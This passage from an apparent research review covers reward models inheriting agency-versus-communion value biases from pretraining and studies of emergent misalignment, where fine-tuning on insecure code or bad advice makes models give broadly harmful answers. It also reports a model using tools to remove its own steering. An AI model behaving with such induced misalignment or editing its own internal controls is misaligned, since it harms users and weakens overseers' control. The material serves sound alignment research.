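In another test, OLMo-2 32B could use tools to add or remove its own steering. It regularly removed negative steering, and did so more often than it removed steering in random directions, but it did not generally add positive steering. Williams found this kind of action, directed at an internal state, missing from the maze study. The steering test shows it only for negative states and in one model.

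### Where a reward model gets its preferences

All of these experiments treat the reward as external. In RLHF, it comes from a reward model, which developers usually build by fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Pretraining could therefore shape both the reward and the model trained on it.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then checked how highly the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "family".

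On questions about the best things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst things, the pattern reversed. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. One developer trained a pair of these models on the same preference data, and one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the other to variants of "Freedom".

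The underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. It appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, so preference tuning can't be its only source.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for the optimum after reward training also works backward: from any two models, it gives the reward that would turn one into the other. To keep very improbable tokens from dominating, Christian and colleagues weighted the result by how often the models would actually use the word:

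score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

where p is the word's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. With the tuned Gemma 2 2B as the first model and the tuned Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

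To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing most of the gap took around 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another group had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

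The preference signal therefore depends partly on the model that is trained on the preference data. This fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that Qwen and Llama kept different weights on informativeness after identical preference training. It also means a bias can enter RLHF twice, through the starting model and through the reward model. Suppose a starting model answers "freedom" three times as often as "love", and annotators like both answers equally. A perfect reward model would leave the odds at 3 to 1. If the reward model comes from the same family and scores "freedom" 0.1 higher, the odds at β = 10 rise to about 8 to 1.

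But the inherited difference is in how the models rank good things, not in how they separate good from bad. Two reward models could agree completely about which words are good, including "freedom" and "love", and still rank those two differently. Pretraining therefore also supplies some of the weights a reward model gives to different good things. The study measured mainly one-word answers and didn't look for the directions inside the reward models that produce the scores.

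### Bad code and bad advice

If one good–bad axis runs through many subjects, training a model to do something bad in one subject might make it worse in all of them. Betley and colleagues reported something like this in 2025. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained model to write insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular aesthetic tastes.

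Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets had similar internal directions for misalignment, with cosines mostly above .8, which seemed to be good evidence for a general direction. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B models after fine-tuning on different datasets, and found that the similarity depends on the form of the training data.

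| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | .77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | .18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | .80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice as conversation and as code | .46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −.12 |

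The fourth row seems to support a broad sense of "bad", since liking out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody. But the conversational datasets are similar partly because they share a format. The fifth row compares the same medical content in two formats, and the cosine is only .46.

As with the Valence-Assent Axis, low cosines alone don't rule out a common evaluative component. A removal test is harder to reconcile with one general direction. Li and colleagues found that removing the medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised that share to 15.28%.

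The harmful fine-tuning also apparently moves a model further toward "bad" on some subjects than on others. Li and colleagues used the model's activations before this fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the training data. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

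*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that the mechanisms behind misalignment in separately fine-tuned models partly overlap. It traced the misalignment to particular attention heads, which pass information between tokens. At three locations the models shared, activations from one model could partly replace those from another.

Emergent misalignment could also occur because fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training. The model would then return to answers it had learned in pretraining, without moving along any good–bad axis. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from. On two large sets of questions, the two versions' harmlessness scores correlated at about .30 on average. Activations from either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model, before the harmful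 fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after it. Pretraining thus has some influence on which questions get harmful answers, but the two versions' average scores usually differed, so the misaligned models had not simply reverted.

Another result in the same study supports both explanations. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people had posted online, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment. Good answers shouldn't push a model toward the bad end of an axis, so some of the effect probably came from losing safety training. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, which a good–bad axis could explain.

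Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence from Betley's group that emergent misalignment can arise in pretrained models. If so, it doesn't require preference tuning to have connected bad code with bad advice. To show that pretraining made the connection, researchers would need to change what a model reads in pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this with small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two variants. The researchers trained the models toward the first variant, then fine-tuned them toward the second on one task and checked how far the change spread.

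For an easy task, the second variant's share of the pretraining data had little effect on how broadly the change spread. But that share was never below 32.5%, so every model had already been trained on many examples of the behaviour that the later fine-tuning brought back. The tasks also lacked the connections between kinds of badness found in human writing. Repeating the experiment in natural language would mean training large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, which the researchers consider too expensive at the scale needed for reliable results.
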